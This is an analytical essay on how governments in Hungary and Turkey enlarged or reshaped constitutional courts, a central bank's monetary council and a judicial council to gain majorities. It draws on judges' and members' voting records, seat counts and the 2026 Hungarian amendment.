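The one-party judges became a majority in April 2013. The study gives Juhász's starting date as 3 April 2011, but this must be an error, as parliament elected him in March 2013. It also doesn't state which departing judge each newcomer replaced, but Salamon must have taken Bihari's seat, or the one-party judges would have become a majority in February.

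Had the court kept eleven seats, the one-party judges would have needed six for a majority. They would have reached six when the second of the three judges who joined in September and November 2014 took office. One of the November arrivals was Ágnes Czine, whose twelve-year term ran to 15 November 2026, according to HírTV's *Toroczkai László* (2026). The four extra seats therefore gave the government a majority seventeen to nineteen months earlier.

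The extra seats also removed the risk that Fidesz would lose its two-thirds majority in parliament before it had completed its majority on the court. With eleven seats, it would first have had to win two-thirds again in the April 2014 general election. Fidesz did win two-thirds, but it couldn't have counted on that in 2011.

The enlargement had created four of the eight seats that the one-party judges held in April 2013, and the other four had become vacant in the ordinary way. The nomination rule mattered more than either source of seats, because under the old committee the opposition could have vetoed every candidate, and there would have been no one-party judges whatever the size of the court.

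Parliament had the votes to add six seats instead of four, which would have given the one-party judges a majority of nine out of seventeen in September 2011. With four new seats, they were one judge short of a majority, and the government waited nineteen months for older judges to leave.

### Twenty-three rulings

The 2015 study tested whether the one-party judges served the government's interests. The three organisations picked 23 rulings from September 2011 to September 2014 in which the court had responded to government policy. Some concerned the political system, including constitutional amendments, the courts, the media and elections. Others concerned property rights, such as a law on tobacco shops, or human rights, such as the treatment of homeless people. The organisations counted a ruling as against the government's probable interests if the court annulled any part of a law, and as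 a win for the government if the law survived.

| | Rulings | For the government | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the one-party majority | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After it | 13 | 10 | 3 |

Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern. If the government's ten wins had been distributed randomly among the 23 cases, the probability of all ten coming after the change of majority would have been about 1 in 4,000.

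But the one-party judges did not all vote alike. The next table shows the number of rulings in which each judge sided with the government, opposed it, or wrote a dissent that was hard to classify. The totals differ because some judges joined late or missed cases.

| Judge | For the government | Against | Unclear | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balsai | 18 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Juhász | 12 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
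| Salamon | 11 | 1 | 0 | 92% |
| Pokol | 19 | 2 | 0 | 90% |
| Dienes-Oehm | 19 | 3 | 0 | 86% |
| Szívós | 19 | 2 | 1 | 86% |
| Szalay | 12 | 8 | 1 | 57% |
| Stumpf | 7 | 14 | 1 | 32% |

Stumpf voted against the government twice as often as he voted for it, although the governing parties alone had chosen him. The government therefore had fewer reliable votes in April 2013 than the eight judges chosen this way. It had about six, and six judges need at least two others for a majority on a court of fifteen.

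The votes of the other six do support the study's main argument. Each dissented in the government's favour from at least two-thirds of the rulings against it. Those who sat on the court before April 2013 were already siding with the government then, but in dissent. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary's Government Has Taken Control of the Constitutional Court* points out that Dienes-Oehm, Pokol and Szívós almost always did so. They hardly had to change their views afterwards, because the court's membership had changed.

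By 2012 the government was already close to having a majority on the court. That year the court struck down the law that lowered the retirement age of ordinary judges, but seven of its fifteen members dissented, including six of the seven one-party judges. The seventh, Bihari, voted with the majority, and Salamon replaced him in February 2013.

### Which rulings depended on the extra seats

All thirteen of the later rulings fell within the months that the enlargement had saved. If the court had still had eleven seats, the one-party judges would have been a minority of four at the time of each ruling. The government would not necessarily have lost all ten of the cases it won, because judges chosen under the old rule often sided with it too.

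The study records the dissents in every case, so the votes can be recounted without the four extra judges. In seven of the government's ten wins, at most four judges dissented, so the government would still have won by at least seven votes to four. In the other three, six or seven judges dissented, none of them from the group that joined in September 2011, so the dissenters would have been the majority on a court of eleven.

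These three rulings concerned the free speech of members of parliament, limits on where parties could put election posters, and the method of electing Budapest's municipal government. All three affected the opposition's ability to compete. The calculation is rough because it assumes that every judge took part and that the other judges would have voted the same way on a smaller court. But it suggests that the four seats decided a minority of the government's wins, and that these were among the wins a governing party would care about most.

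The other seven wins need a different explanation, which lies partly in the text of the constitution. In May 2013 the court declined to review the substance of the Fourth Amendment, and only four judges dissented. The amendment had just barred such a review, so a judge with no loyalty to Fidesz could reasonably have joined the majority. The new majority and the new text came within weeks of each other, and the study cannot separate their effects.

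The three organisations also chose the cases for their political importance, after hypothesising that Fidesz had changed the rules to get compliant judges. Important cases are the right ones for testing loyalty under pressure, but they can't show how the court decided ordinary cases. The coding counts every surviving law as a favour to the government, even if the law was constitutional. The ten earlier cases may simply have involved worse laws than the thirteen later ones.

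Votes on the court are also secret. Following the convention among Hungarian constitutional lawyers, the study counts a judge as having supported a ruling unless the judge published or joined a dissent. But judges have no duty to dissent in writing, so the results could miss some opposition to the government after April 2013 and some support for it before.

### What the parliament of 2026 did

In April 2026 a new party, Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament and ended sixteen years of Fidesz government. Fidesz-led parliaments had elected all fifteen of the Constitutional Court's judges. By the seat formula, a government with no allies on a fifteen-member court needs sixteen new seats for a majority, but Tisza removed judges instead of adding seats.

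Parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law in July by 139 votes to 6, Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* reported. That was more than two-thirds of its 199 members. The amendment restored the age limit of seventy and applied it to sitting judges. This ended the terms of four judges on 1 September, including the court's president, Péter Polt. A fifth, Csaba Hende, had already lost his seat in July. The amendment barred long-serving legislators from standing for parliament again and barred anyone ineligible for parliament from sitting on the court. Hende, a former Fidesz legislator, fell under both provisions, according to Origo's *Reformtervek, átalakulás és a Sólyom László által megteremtett joggyakorlat* (2026).

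Parliament elected Pál Sonnevend to Hende's seat in late July. On 15 September it elected five more judges by 137 votes to 6, four for the seats that had just become vacant and one to succeed Czine in November. ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026) reported that Fidesz and the KDNP called the process illegitimate and walked out before the vote. The new judges will serve nine years because the amendment also reversed the longer terms.

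Once Czine's successor takes office, Tisza's parliament will have chosen six of the fifteen judges. The other nine were appointed during the Fidesz years. Four new seats would give Tisza's choices ten of nineteen, and Tisza has the votes to create them, but as of November 2026 the court still had fifteen seats. The Fidesz-era judges may be less united than their origins suggest. 444 reported that in June, before any of the removals, seven judges blocked a draft ruling that would have sided entirely with Tamás Sulyok, the head of state whom Tisza wanted to remove.

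Tisza kept the nomination rule. The far-right opposition party Mi Hazánk put forward five candidates in September, but the justice committee backed only Tisza's. 24.hu's *Bárki véleményezheti, hogyan válasszák meg Polt Péter utódját* (2026) quoted the law professor Péter Hack, who considered Sonnevend an excellent candidate but saw no real difference between Tisza's one-party selection and Fidesz's. ČT24's *Maďarský parlament schválil nového ústavního soudce. Jako za Orbána, zní kritika* reported that Amnesty International made a similar complaint about Sonnevend's election and its speed.

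The Hungarian Helsinki Committee wanted the government to go further. In its opinion on the draft amendment, it argued that security of tenure exists to protect the rule of law and may be set aside when officials have helped to dismantle the rule of law. It proposed ending the term of every judge elected by one side alone and keeping only those chosen by agreement with the opposition. New rules would then have to give the current opposition a real say in choosing successors. *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, by three of the Committee's staff (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026), added that these rules should prevent the opposition from stalling the election of judges indefinitely.

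A future government with two-thirds of parliament could cite the proposal as a precedent for clearing out the court again. The Committee saw this risk and asked for detailed published reasons, though reasons alone would not bind such a majority. The Committee's argument about nominations is harder to answer, because under the current rule the next party to win two-thirds can do what Fidesz and Tisza have both done.

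Other parts of the amendment strengthened the court. The judges again elect their own president and can again review tax and budget laws in full. A draft law published in July would also have guaranteed that the court's budget never fell below the previous year's. Infostart's *Fontos védőhálót veszíthet el az Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) reported that by November the government had proposed abolishing that minimum. Parliament could then cut the court's funding, except for the judges' salaries, which a separate rule fixes.

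## Hungary's central bank council, 2010 to 2013

The coalition that enlarged Hungary's Constitutional Court also added two seats to the council that sets the country's interest rates, and filled both in March 2013. The members it had appointed to ordinary vacancies had already been outvoting the central bank's governor since August 2012.

### Who sets the interest rate

The Monetary Council of Hungary's central bank, the Magyar Nemzeti Bank (MNB), sets the base rate, the benchmark for other interest rates in forints, the national currency. Under the central bank act in force from January 2012 (translated by Magyar Nemzeti Bank, 2012), the council chooses the rate and the governor puts it into force by decree. The governor chairs the meetings but has one vote, like every other member. Governor András Simor signed *MNB Decree 25/2012* (Magyar Nemzeti Bank, 2012), which cut the rate to 5.75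 per cent, although he had voted against the cut that day.

When Viktor Orbán's coalition won the 2010 election, the council had seven members. Governor Simor and his two deputies, Ferenc Karvalits and Júlia Király, had begun six-year terms in 2007. The other four were external members, who had no executive post at the bank, and their six-year terms had begun on 1 March 2005.

Four of the council's members in 2010 had been appointed in 2005 through an enlargement. Portfolio's *Hungary Parliament approves new Monetary Council member Bánfi* (2005) reported that a controversial change in the law had let Prime Minister Ferenc Gyurcsány add four members. Magyar Nemzeti Bank's list of members' terms implies that the council grew from nine to thirteen. In 2007 parliament set the size at five to seven, and the council shrank as earlier appointees left. The terms of all four 2005 appointees would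 end on the same day in 2011.

### Who chose the members, and how many

In late November 2010, with those four terms about to end, lawmakers proposed that parliament, rather than the country's president, should appoint the external members. According to Central Banking's *ECB blasts Budapest again*, the European Central Bank (ECB) condemned the plan, which gave parliament the power to hire and fire four of the seven members. Parliament adopted the plan anyway and filled the four seats in 2011.

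This gave members chosen by the governing parties a majority within a year of the election. Under the seat formula, a government with no allies on a seven-member council would have needed to add eight seats to get a majority.

The enlargement came later, under a new central bank act that parliament passed on 30 December 2011. The act allowed the council to grow from seven members to nine and the number of deputy governors to rise from two to three, as the Budapest lawyer István Gárdos explained. The third deputy governor would also sit on the council. The prime minister nominated deputy governors for the president to appoint, and parliament elected the external members, so the governing side could choose the new members either way.

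### The objections from Europe

The ECB (2011) had warned about the larger council a week before the act passed. It saw no sign that the drafters had considered what Hungary's central bank needed, and it was concerned that the extra members and deputy governors "could be used to influence the decision-making process". It also complained that Hungary had extensively revised its central bank law three times in eighteen months.

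The MNB objected too. Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *Summary of the opinion of the MNB concerning the Government's proposal* argued that five to seven members was the best size for a country like Hungary, and that two deputy governors had been enough since 2007. It also asked that members be appointed at different times, so that their terms would not all end together, and that the governor have a right to comment on candidates.

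Hungary had a strong reason to listen to objections, because it wanted a loan of €15 billion or more from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). D&T's *Hungarian parliament passes controversial central bank act* described the planned act as one of the main reasons negotiators had left the loan talks in mid-December. The European Commission opened infringement proceedings on 17 January 2012, and its doubts included the larger council and the additional deputy governor, according to euinside's *The EC draws a bead on Hungary because of the central bank*. The IMF applied pressure less directly, by saying that the support of the European institutions would be critical to any new loan programme.

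Orbán was dismissive at first. He called insistence on central bank independence "a European fashion", XpatLoop's *Orbán Rejects Outside Interference In Hungary, Brushes Off Central Bank Independence* (2012) reported, and said parliament had already accepted thirteen of the EU's fifteen observations on the bill. By April his government was offering concessions. XpatLoop's *Ministry Submits Amendments To Hungary's Central Bank Law* (2012) listed them:

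- No government representative would attend council meetings.
- The council would not have to send its agenda to the cabinet.
- The act would lose its clauses on dismissing council members.
- The bank would not merge with the financial regulator.

The size of the council was not on the list, and the MNB had already pointed out that the government's proposal left the enlargement unchanged. Parliament passed the amendments on 6 July by 283 votes to 30, according to Agence Europe's *Central Bank law introduced* (2012). The European Commission (2012) closed its case on 19 July.

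The government withdrew several other provisions in response to the objections but kept the two new council seats. It left them empty until Simor's term as governor ended on 2 March 2013, then filled them within days. Budapest Business Journal's *Matolcsy takes central bank governor oath* reported that the appointments of Ádám Balog as a deputy governor and Gyula Pleschinger as an external member raised the council from seven members to nine. The new governor, György Matolcsy, had been Orbán's economy minister until that week.

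### Seven votes of four to three

Under Simor, the decisive votes all took place on the seven-member council. According to Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *Minutes of the Monetary Council Meeting* (2012), the four external members (Andrea Bártfai-Mager, János Cinkotai, Ferenc Gerhardt and György Kocziszky) voted on 28 August 2012 to cut the base rate from 7.00 to 6.75 per cent, while Simor, Karvalits and Király voted to keep it unchanged. The members split the same way at each of the next six rate meetings.

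| Meeting | Base rate | Vote for the cut | A main point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2012 | 7.00% to 6.75% | 4–3 | Whether cheaper credit would help growth |
| 25 September 2012 | 6.75% to 6.50% | 4–3 | Whether the slump was cyclical or structural |
| 30 October 2012 | 6.50% to 6.25% | 4–3 | How much spare capacity the economy had |
| 27 November 2012 | 6.25% to 6.00% | 4–3 | Whether new taxes on companies would raise prices |
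| 18 December 2012 | 6.00% to 5.75% | 4–3 | Whether companies would raise prices or cut wages and jobs |
| 29 January 2013 | 5.75% to 5.50% | 4–3 | Why the forint had fallen |
| 26 February 2013 | 5.50% to 5.25% | 4–3 | Whether earlier cuts had weakened the forint |

The external members cut the interest rate by 1.75 percentage points against the governor's wishes. None of them held a seat added to the council; they had replaced the four members whose terms ended in March 2011.

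The four external members had not always voted together. In July 2012 the council voted five to two to keep the rate at 7 per cent, with Cinkotai and Kocziszky voting for a cut, according to XpatLoop's *Hungarian Monetary Council Wary Of Inflation Risks* (2012). Bártfai-Mager and Gerhardt sided with the governor that month and changed their votes in August. The council had also raised rates in November and December 2011, according to Currency Thoughts' *First Hungarian Central Bank Rate Cut since April 2010* (2012). If all seven members voted, at least one external member must have supported each rise.

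### Were the cuts justified?

The August decision surprised sixteen of the nineteen economists in a Reuters poll, who had expected no change. Inflation was 5.8 per cent, almost double the bank's 3 per cent target, but the economy was in recession. Output in the second quarter was 1.2 per cent lower than a year earlier, and unemployment was 10.9 per cent.

The majority argued that inflation was high because of tax increases and food prices, which would eventually stop pushing it up. With so much spare capacity, companies would struggle to pass on their costs. Investors had also become less worried about Hungary, and the ECB had cut its rates twice, so one member thought leaving the Hungarian rate at 7 per cent would amount to tightening policy.

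Simor's side replied that inflation was above the bank's forecast and that people might start to expect it to stay high. Banks were reluctant to lend whatever the interest rate, so a cut would do little for growth. A weaker forint would also hurt the many households with debts in foreign currencies. In August some members wanted at least to wait for the staff's next forecast.

That forecast gave Simor's side some support. Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *Minutes of the Monetary Council Meeting* (2012) for September show that the staff's central projection was consistent with keeping the rate at its August level. The majority relied instead on an alternative scenario with more spare capacity and cut the rate again.

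Inflation then fell faster than Simor's side had expected, from 6.6 per cent in September 2012 to 1.7 per cent in April 2013, according to Central Bank News (2013). The majority's forecast was more accurate, though the government had helped by lowering prices it controlled, such as household energy bills. In the December minutes from Magyar Nemzeti Bank (2012), some members called this "repressed inflation" and expected it to push prices up later.

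The cuts were therefore defensible, but this doesn't settle whether the external members were independent, since a member who wanted to please the government could have voted for the same cuts. The law forbade members to take instructions from the government, but the minutes record arguments rather than motives. The split matched the route of appointment seven times in a row, which is suspicious. It could also be innocent, because the governor and his deputies ran the bank and may have trusted its staff's forecasts more than outsiders did. The July vote and the rate rises of 2011 also count against the idea that parliament had installed four members who would vote for lower rates on demand.

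### What the two added seats changed

The nine-member council cut the rate to 5 per cent at its first rate meeting, on 26 March 2013. If members voted according to who had chosen them, the two new members could not have decided the outcome, because Matolcsy and the four external members already held five of the seven existing votes. The new members raised that to seven of nine. Only Karvalits and Király remained from Simor's side.

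Karvalits and Király had both left by the next rate meeting. Karvalits's term ended in late March, and Király resigned about three months before hers was due to end. Budapest Business Journal's *PM nominates Ferenc Gerhardt as MNB deputy governor* reported that the council would shrink back to seven members. Orbán's side had chosen all those who remained. On 23 April the five members present, including Pleschinger, voted unanimously to cut the rate to 4.75 per cent, according to Magyar Nemzeti Bank (2013). bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's rate setters again united in June’s rate cut decision* (2013) reported that all seven members voted in June for a cut to 4.25 per cent.

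The third deputy governor's post mattered more for its powers than for its vote. In her resignation letter, which D&T quoted, Király complained that Matolcsy had put the staff who prepared the council's decisions under Balog, who she thought lacked the necessary knowledge and experience. An enlargement that creates an executive post can therefore change what the other members read before they vote. The new post also contributed to the early departure of an incumbent, Király, although she had wider objections to how Matolcsy ran the bank.

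### Waiting for terms to end

Waiting for terms to expire was quicker and easier for Orbán's government than it usually is, because four of the seven members' terms ended on the same day. The government also did not have to defend the four replacements as an enlargement, although it did have to defend changing who appointed them.

Filling the two extra seats earlier would probably have made little difference. If two firm supporters of lower rates had joined in January 2012 and everyone else had voted as they did, the July vote would still have gone against a cut, by five to four instead of five to two. The seven votes from August onward would have favored a cut by six to three instead of four to three.

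Staggering the terms, as the MNB proposed, would have protected better against what happened in 2011 than capping the number of seats. If the external members' terms had ended one at a time, a year apart, the government would have had one appointee out of seven in 2011 and two in 2012. It would then have had to persuade existing members, wait longer or add far more than two seats.

### A seat to fill later

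The empty seats were still useful to the government as insurance. Each of the seven cuts from August 2012 to February 2013 passed by a single vote, so if one external member had switched sides, the government's side would have had only three of the seven votes. Filling the two empty seats with its supporters could then have restored its majority, five votes to four. The members whose votes mattered most may have understood this, but nothing in the minutes suggests that it influenced them.

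Because the seats were left empty, the argument about the law also took place before the appointments. The ECB has a right to comment on draft laws that affect a national central bank, so it objected in December 2011, when nobody knew who would fill the seats or when. By March 2013 the Commission had closed its case. Hungary also depended less on the loan, since the government had sold bonds in foreign currency. Magyar Nemzeti Bank (2013) recorded in its February minutes that the sale had reduced the country's financing risks.

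The government needed only to make two appointments under an act already in force. If the act had fixed the council at seven members, a coalition with two-thirds of parliament could still have amended it in March 2013. But it would have had to publish a new draft and consult the ECB again when a former minister was about to take over the bank.

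## Turkey's Constitutional Court and judicial council, 2010 to 2017

On 12 September 2010, Turkish voters approved constitutional amendments that enlarged the Constitutional Court from eleven regular members to seventeen and the council that appoints and disciplines judges from seven members to twenty-two. Judges and prosecutors elected ten of the council's fifteen additional members, whereas in Hungary the governing coalition chose everyone who filled the new seats on the Constitutional Court. People still disagree about whether the Turkish reform made the council more open or gave the government control of it.

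### The governing party and the senior judges

The High Council of Judges and Prosecutors (HSYK, its Turkish initials) controlled the careers of judges and prosecutors, from appointment and promotion to transfer and dismissal. Under the 1982 constitution it had seven regular members, according to Çalı and Durmuş's *Judicial Self-Government as Experimental Constitutional Politics*. The minister of justice chaired it, and the ministry's undersecretary also had a seat by right. The president filled the other five seats from candidates nominated by the country's two highest appeal courts, three from the Court of Cassation and two from the Council of State, which hears administrative cases.

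The council in turn chose new members for those two courts. The legal scholar Aslı Bâli, quoted on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, called the result "a self-perpetuating oligarchy of judges" that promoted only like-minded colleagues.

The Constitutional Court, which can annul laws, was a separate body, but the high courts had a strong influence there too. The president appointed all eleven regular members but had to choose eight from lists of three names that other institutions, mainly the high courts, drew up. These details come from *Report on Independence, Impartiality and Administration of the Judiciary* (2011), which the German law professor Giegerich wrote for the European Commission.

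Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's Justice and Development Party (AKP), which had Islamist roots, had governed Turkey since November 2002. *Changing of the Guard* (Jenkins, 2010) reports that most senior judges had risen when promotion required strict secularism. In 2008 the Constitutional Court annulled a constitutional amendment on headscarves, ruling that it violated secularism. The same year the AKP survived a court case seeking to dissolve it. The party's position was stronger in the lower ranks of the judiciary, because about 4,000 of the country's nearly 10,500 judges and prosecutors had entered the profession since it came to power.

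### What the amendments changed

Parliament passed the amendments in May 2010 with the votes of more than three-fifths but fewer than two-thirds of its members, so they needed a referendum. Turnout was about 74 per cent, and 58 per cent voted yes. The package included the court's enlargement, which some of the literature dates to 2012. That date may come from another of the amendments, which let individuals petition the court from September 2012.

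Before the referendum, opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to annul the whole package, so the sitting judges had to rule on the enlargement of their own court. In July 2010 they let the new seats stand. The constitution allowed them to review amendments only on procedural grounds.

The court did, however, strike out a voting rule. When an institution nominated three candidates for a seat on the court, parliament's text gave each member of that institution one vote, so that a minority could get a name onto the list. The court held that this deprived voters of a say over the other two names. After the ruling, each voter had three votes, and a majority that voted together could choose the whole list. Giegerich found the reasoning unconvincing and thought the court had exceeded its powers. In the same ruling, the court also struck out rules for electing the judicial council.

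The table shows who filled the council's regular seats before the referendum, after it, and after a further change in 2017.

| Who fills the seats | 1982–2010 | 2010–2017 | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister and undersecretary, by right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| High courts | 5 (the president picked from their candidates) | 5 | 0 |
| President, by free choice within set professions | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Judges and prosecutors, by election | 0 | 10 | 0 |
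| Justice Academy, which trains judges | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parliament | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 7 | 22 | 13 |

By the seat formula, a government with two allies on a seven-member council needs four new seats for a majority of six votes out of eleven. The 2010 amendments added fifteen seats, but the president filled only four of them. The executive now held six of the twenty-two seats, or 27 per cent, down from 29 per cent. The high courts kept their five seats, but their share fell from 71 per cent to 23 per cent. Decisions required twelve votes, so control of the council depended on the ten members whom judges and prosecutors would elect.

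The president still appointed fourteen of the Constitutional Court's seventeen members. He had to choose ten from lists of three candidates but could choose the other four freely from certain professions. Previously, he had chosen three of eleven freely. Parliament elected the remaining three members, also from lists. Election required a two-thirds vote in the first round, an absolute majority in the second and only a plurality in the third, so a governing party with a majority did not need opposition votes. New members would serve a single twelve-year term instead of staying until they were sixty-five.

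The amendments abolished the court's substitute members. Under Provisional Article 18 of the constitution, the four substitutes in office became regular members, which left only two of the six new seats for parliament to fill immediately. The amendments increased the number of substitutes on the council from five to twelve.

### The case for the reform

The council had once been almost as large. As Çalı and Durmuş describe, the 1961 constitution gave it eighteen regular members. The Court of Cassation, senior judges of the lower courts and parliament each elected six, and the minister of justice could attend but not vote. After the 1971 military intervention the council shrank to eleven, all from the Court of Cassation, and after the 1980 coup to seven. A supporter of the 2010 reform could fairly say that it restored an electorate the generals had taken away. Yazıcı (2010), in *Turkey’s Constitutional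 Amendments*, listed greater democratic legitimacy for the judiciary among the package's aims.

The council also gained powers. It took over the ministry's inspectors who investigated judges, and the minister could no longer take part in the three chambers that did most of the council's work. Jenkins reported that the government's October draft of the law on the council omitted a promised separate budget, but the law parliament passed in December included one.

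The right of individual petition was the best reason for a larger Constitutional Court. It allowed anyone who had exhausted other remedies to complain to the court about a breach of rights protected by both the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. Two chambers would hear these complaints, each with a deputy president and seven other members. With the court's president, that makes seventeen, so the number of seats matched the planned structure. As in Hungary, though, the seats were added before the cases arrived, in Turkey about two years before.

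The Venice Commission supported the changes to the council. In its *Opinion on the Composition of the Council of Judges and Prosecutors* (2024), the Commission recalled its positive assessment of the draft legislation and described the council of 2010 as much broader and more pluralistic. The earlier assessment, the *Interim Opinion on the Draft Law on the High Council for judges* (2010), concerned the rules and dates from 17–18 December, a week after parliament had passed the law and two months after the first elections. Some Commission members had sent comments earlier, and Giegerich thought these had led to changes in the draft.

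The European Union's enlargement commissioner, Štefan Füle, also welcomed the direct election of council members by some 12,000 judges and prosecutors, according to Dünya's *EU enlargement chief fule praises recent judicial elections*. But the government had ignored the EU's advice that the minister of justice should not sit on the council.

### The ministry's list

On 11 October 2010, before the elections, the old council's leading judge, Kadir Özbek, resigned in protest with three other regular members and three substitutes (European Sources Online, *Members of Turkish judiciary watchdog quit*, 2010). The high courts still had the right to fill five seats, so the government's opponents lost no votes through the resignations.

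Six days later, judges and prosecutors chose ten regular members and six substitutes from 207 candidates. According to Jenkins, the justice ministry had quietly circulated a list of its sixteen preferred candidates. All sixteen won, with nearly two-thirds of the votes. Three of them were AKP-appointed officials, including a deputy undersecretary at the ministry.

The Constitutional Court had made such a sweep easier by striking out the rule that limited each voter to one candidate. When voters can choose as many candidates as there are seats, a disciplined two-thirds majority wins every seat. With one vote each, an organised third of the electorate could have won about three of the ten regular seats.

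President Abdullah Gül, a former AKP prime minister, named his four members on 22 October. Jenkins wrote that all four had a reputation for personal loyalty to Gül. If every member with a tie to the government voted with it, the government would have sixteen of the twenty-two votes. Even without Gül's appointees, Jenkins counted the twelve votes it needed from the minister, the undersecretary and the ten elected members. Çalı and Durmuş list the minister as a non-voting chair, which would still leave the government with fifteen votes in total.

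The two camps on the council soon disagreed. A member from the Court of Cassation proposed reassigning the prosecutors in the Ergenekon case, an investigation into an alleged plot to overthrow the government, and a majority refused. The council also demoted İlhan Cihaner, a chief prosecutor who had uncovered evidence that AKP supporters were rigging state contracts, and moved him to another city. Members from the high courts objected. These decisions are consistent with a loyal majority but do not prove that one existed, because Cihaner was on trial on a terrorism charge at the time and there can be good reasons not to replace prosecutors during a case.

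### Pluralism or capture

The new council's rules made it plural. They gave the executive a smaller share of the seats than before and let lower-court judges vote for members for the first time in almost forty years. But a list from a government ministry won every elected seat in the first election, which made the council look captured. Esen (2025), in *Judicial transformation in a competitive authoritarian regime*, argues that populist governments use the language of democratisation to conceal an assault on the courts, with the AKP as the example.

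The government's motives are hard to infer from the amendments. The one-vote rule, for example, would have helped minorities, which suggests a real interest in pluralism. But it would also have helped the AKP, because the minority at the high courts was friendlier to the party.

The size of the ministry's victory is also hard to interpret. Even if all 4,000 judges and prosecutors who had joined under the AKP supported the list, winning two-thirds of the vote on a full turnout would have required about 3,000 votes from colleagues who had joined earlier. Some of them probably resented the high judges who had controlled their promotions and would have voted for change in any free election. Others may have supported the list out of fear. Jenkins described an opaque process with so many ballot boxes that people feared the ministry could identify who had voted against its list, and several prosecutors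 privately mentioned what had happened to Cihaner.

Two facts decide between the readings. The first is whether the ballot was secret and free of pressure from the ministry. Voters could not easily be confident that it was, because the minister chaired the body that controlled their careers. The second is how the winners behaved when the government had something to lose, which nobody could know in 2010.

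Jenkins expected objections from the council's high court members to fade over time, because the council would choose the successors of the judges who had elected them. In February 2011 parliament sped this up by considerably increasing the number of judges on the Court of Cassation and the Council of State. The courts' backlog was a strong argument for the increase, with about 1.8 million cases pending at the Court of Cassation alone. But the increase also let the new council add members to the courts that filled five of its own seats and drew up lists of candidates for the Constitutional Court.

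### How the enlarged court voted

Varol, Garoupa and Dalla Pellegrina (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Judicial Transformation in Turkey*, tested whether the reforms changed the Constitutional Court's behaviour. In a random sample of 200 cases from 2007 to 2014, they found a significant break in the court's ideological position in 2010, followed by a conservative shift that grew over time. However, the shift had not yet had a statistically significant effect on case outcomes.

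These findings are compatible, because judges can shift a long way in one direction before they change who wins. The same happened in Hungary, where most of the judges chosen by the governing parties dissented in the government's favor before they had a majority. One would also expect a gradual shift in Turkey, because the reform brought in only two new judges immediately and left the rest to later vacancies.

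The study found no significant effect on outcomes, but this is weak evidence that there was none. It covered two hundred cases over eight years, or about twenty-five a year, and a random sample includes many cases in which the government has little at stake. The Hungarian study has the opposite weakness, since it covered only politically important rulings.

Sener's thesis at Sabancı University examined only annulment actions, in which the court decides whether to strike down a law. It found that justices were significantly less likely to vote for unconstitutionality between 2010 and 2016 than between 2002 and 2010. The thesis covers two more years than the study by Varol and colleagues and measures individual votes, so its finding doesn't necessarily contradict theirs. It doesn't establish whether the court followed the law more closely before or after 2010. The AKP had long complained that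 secularist judges annulled its measures for ideological reasons, and if they did, the drop in votes for unconstitutionality could be a correction.

### The break with the Gülen movement

The council faced its hardest test in December 2013. Followers of the US-based cleric Fethullah Gülen had risen to important positions in the police, judiciary and civil service while their movement was allied with the AKP. On 17 December the authorities detained the sons of three ministers on suspicion of corruption, and on 25 December a second round of investigations extended to Erdoğan's son. The government called the investigations an attempted coup by a "parallel structure" under Gülen's control. Gülen denied using his influence in this way.

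According to Giegerich (2014), in *Reform of the High Council of Judges and Public Prosecutors*, the government then ordered police to tell their superiors about criminal complaints, which would have warned the government of further investigations. On 26 December the council publicly criticised the order as a violation of judicial independence. On 30 December the new minister of justice ruled that the council needed his approval for any further public statement.

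The council then helped the government. On 15 January 2014 the minister asked it to change the membership of its chambers, and a majority agreed. Two members of the First Chamber, which handles transfers, were exchanged for members of other chambers. The chamber already had a third new member, the undersecretary the minister had newly appointed. The next day it voted six to one, with all three new members in the majority, to transfer the chief prosecutors whose offices had run the corruption investigations. The new chief prosecutors then reassigned the investigating prosecutors to other work.

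So the government gained a reliable chamber without adding a seat. Çalı and Durmuş write that the crisis exposed the political deals behind the 2010 amendments and confirmed critics' fears that the government had wanted loyal judges. But those deals had brought in allies who were not all followers of the government, so it's misleading to describe the members elected in 2010 simply as loyal. The seat formula assumes that allies remain allies, and in Turkey the alliance lasted about three years after the enlargement.

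The judicial council's criticism of the government doesn't prove that it was independent either, because members who answered to a rival faction would also have objected to the police order. But the council's objection had a legal basis, since the Council of State suspended the order on 27 December because it considered the order contrary to the code of criminal procedure.

### The law of February 2014

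The constitution fixed the council's size and the sources of its members, and the government thought an amendment would take too long, so it used an ordinary law, No. 6524, which parliament adopted on 15 February 2014. The law let the minister decide which members sat in which chamber. It also ended the terms of the council's secretary general, inspectors, rapporteur judges and administrative staff, and let the minister appoint replacements. The twenty-two members kept their seats but lost much of their control over the council's work.

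The Constitutional Court struck down most of these provisions on 10 April. Its rulings have no retroactive effect, so the appointments the minister had already made remained valid. In June parliament restored the earlier rules where the court had required it.

The court ruled against the government in other sensitive cases that spring. On 2 April 2014 it held that blocking Twitter violated freedom of expression, and on 29 May it held the same about YouTube. Both cases came through individual petitions, which the 2010 amendments had introduced. The enlarged court stopped the government on matters the government cared about a great deal, which is strong evidence that the amendments had not already captured the court. But these are only a few cases, and the study by Varol and colleagues ends in the same year, with the conservative shift still growing.

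The Constitutional Court upheld the part of the February law that changed the Justice Academy, whose general assembly elects one member of the council. The law increased the ministry's seats in that assembly from eight to eleven and let the minister appoint six judges and prosecutors to it. Enlarging the assembly in this way gave ministry staff and the minister's appointees a majority, and so gave the government influence over a council seat that it could not fill directly.

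### The second council election

The four-year terms of the 2010 members ended in 2014, and this time the government campaigned openly. It backed a list called Unity in the Judiciary. The list's spokesman promised that its members would "work in harmony with the executive", according to Al-Monitor (2014). A rival list represented more secular judges, and candidates close to the Gülen movement stood as independents. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *HSYK Elections and the Future of Judicial Independence in Turkey* reported that police officers distributed leaflets for the government's candidates and that the government promised judges and prosecutors a pay rise of 1,155 lira.

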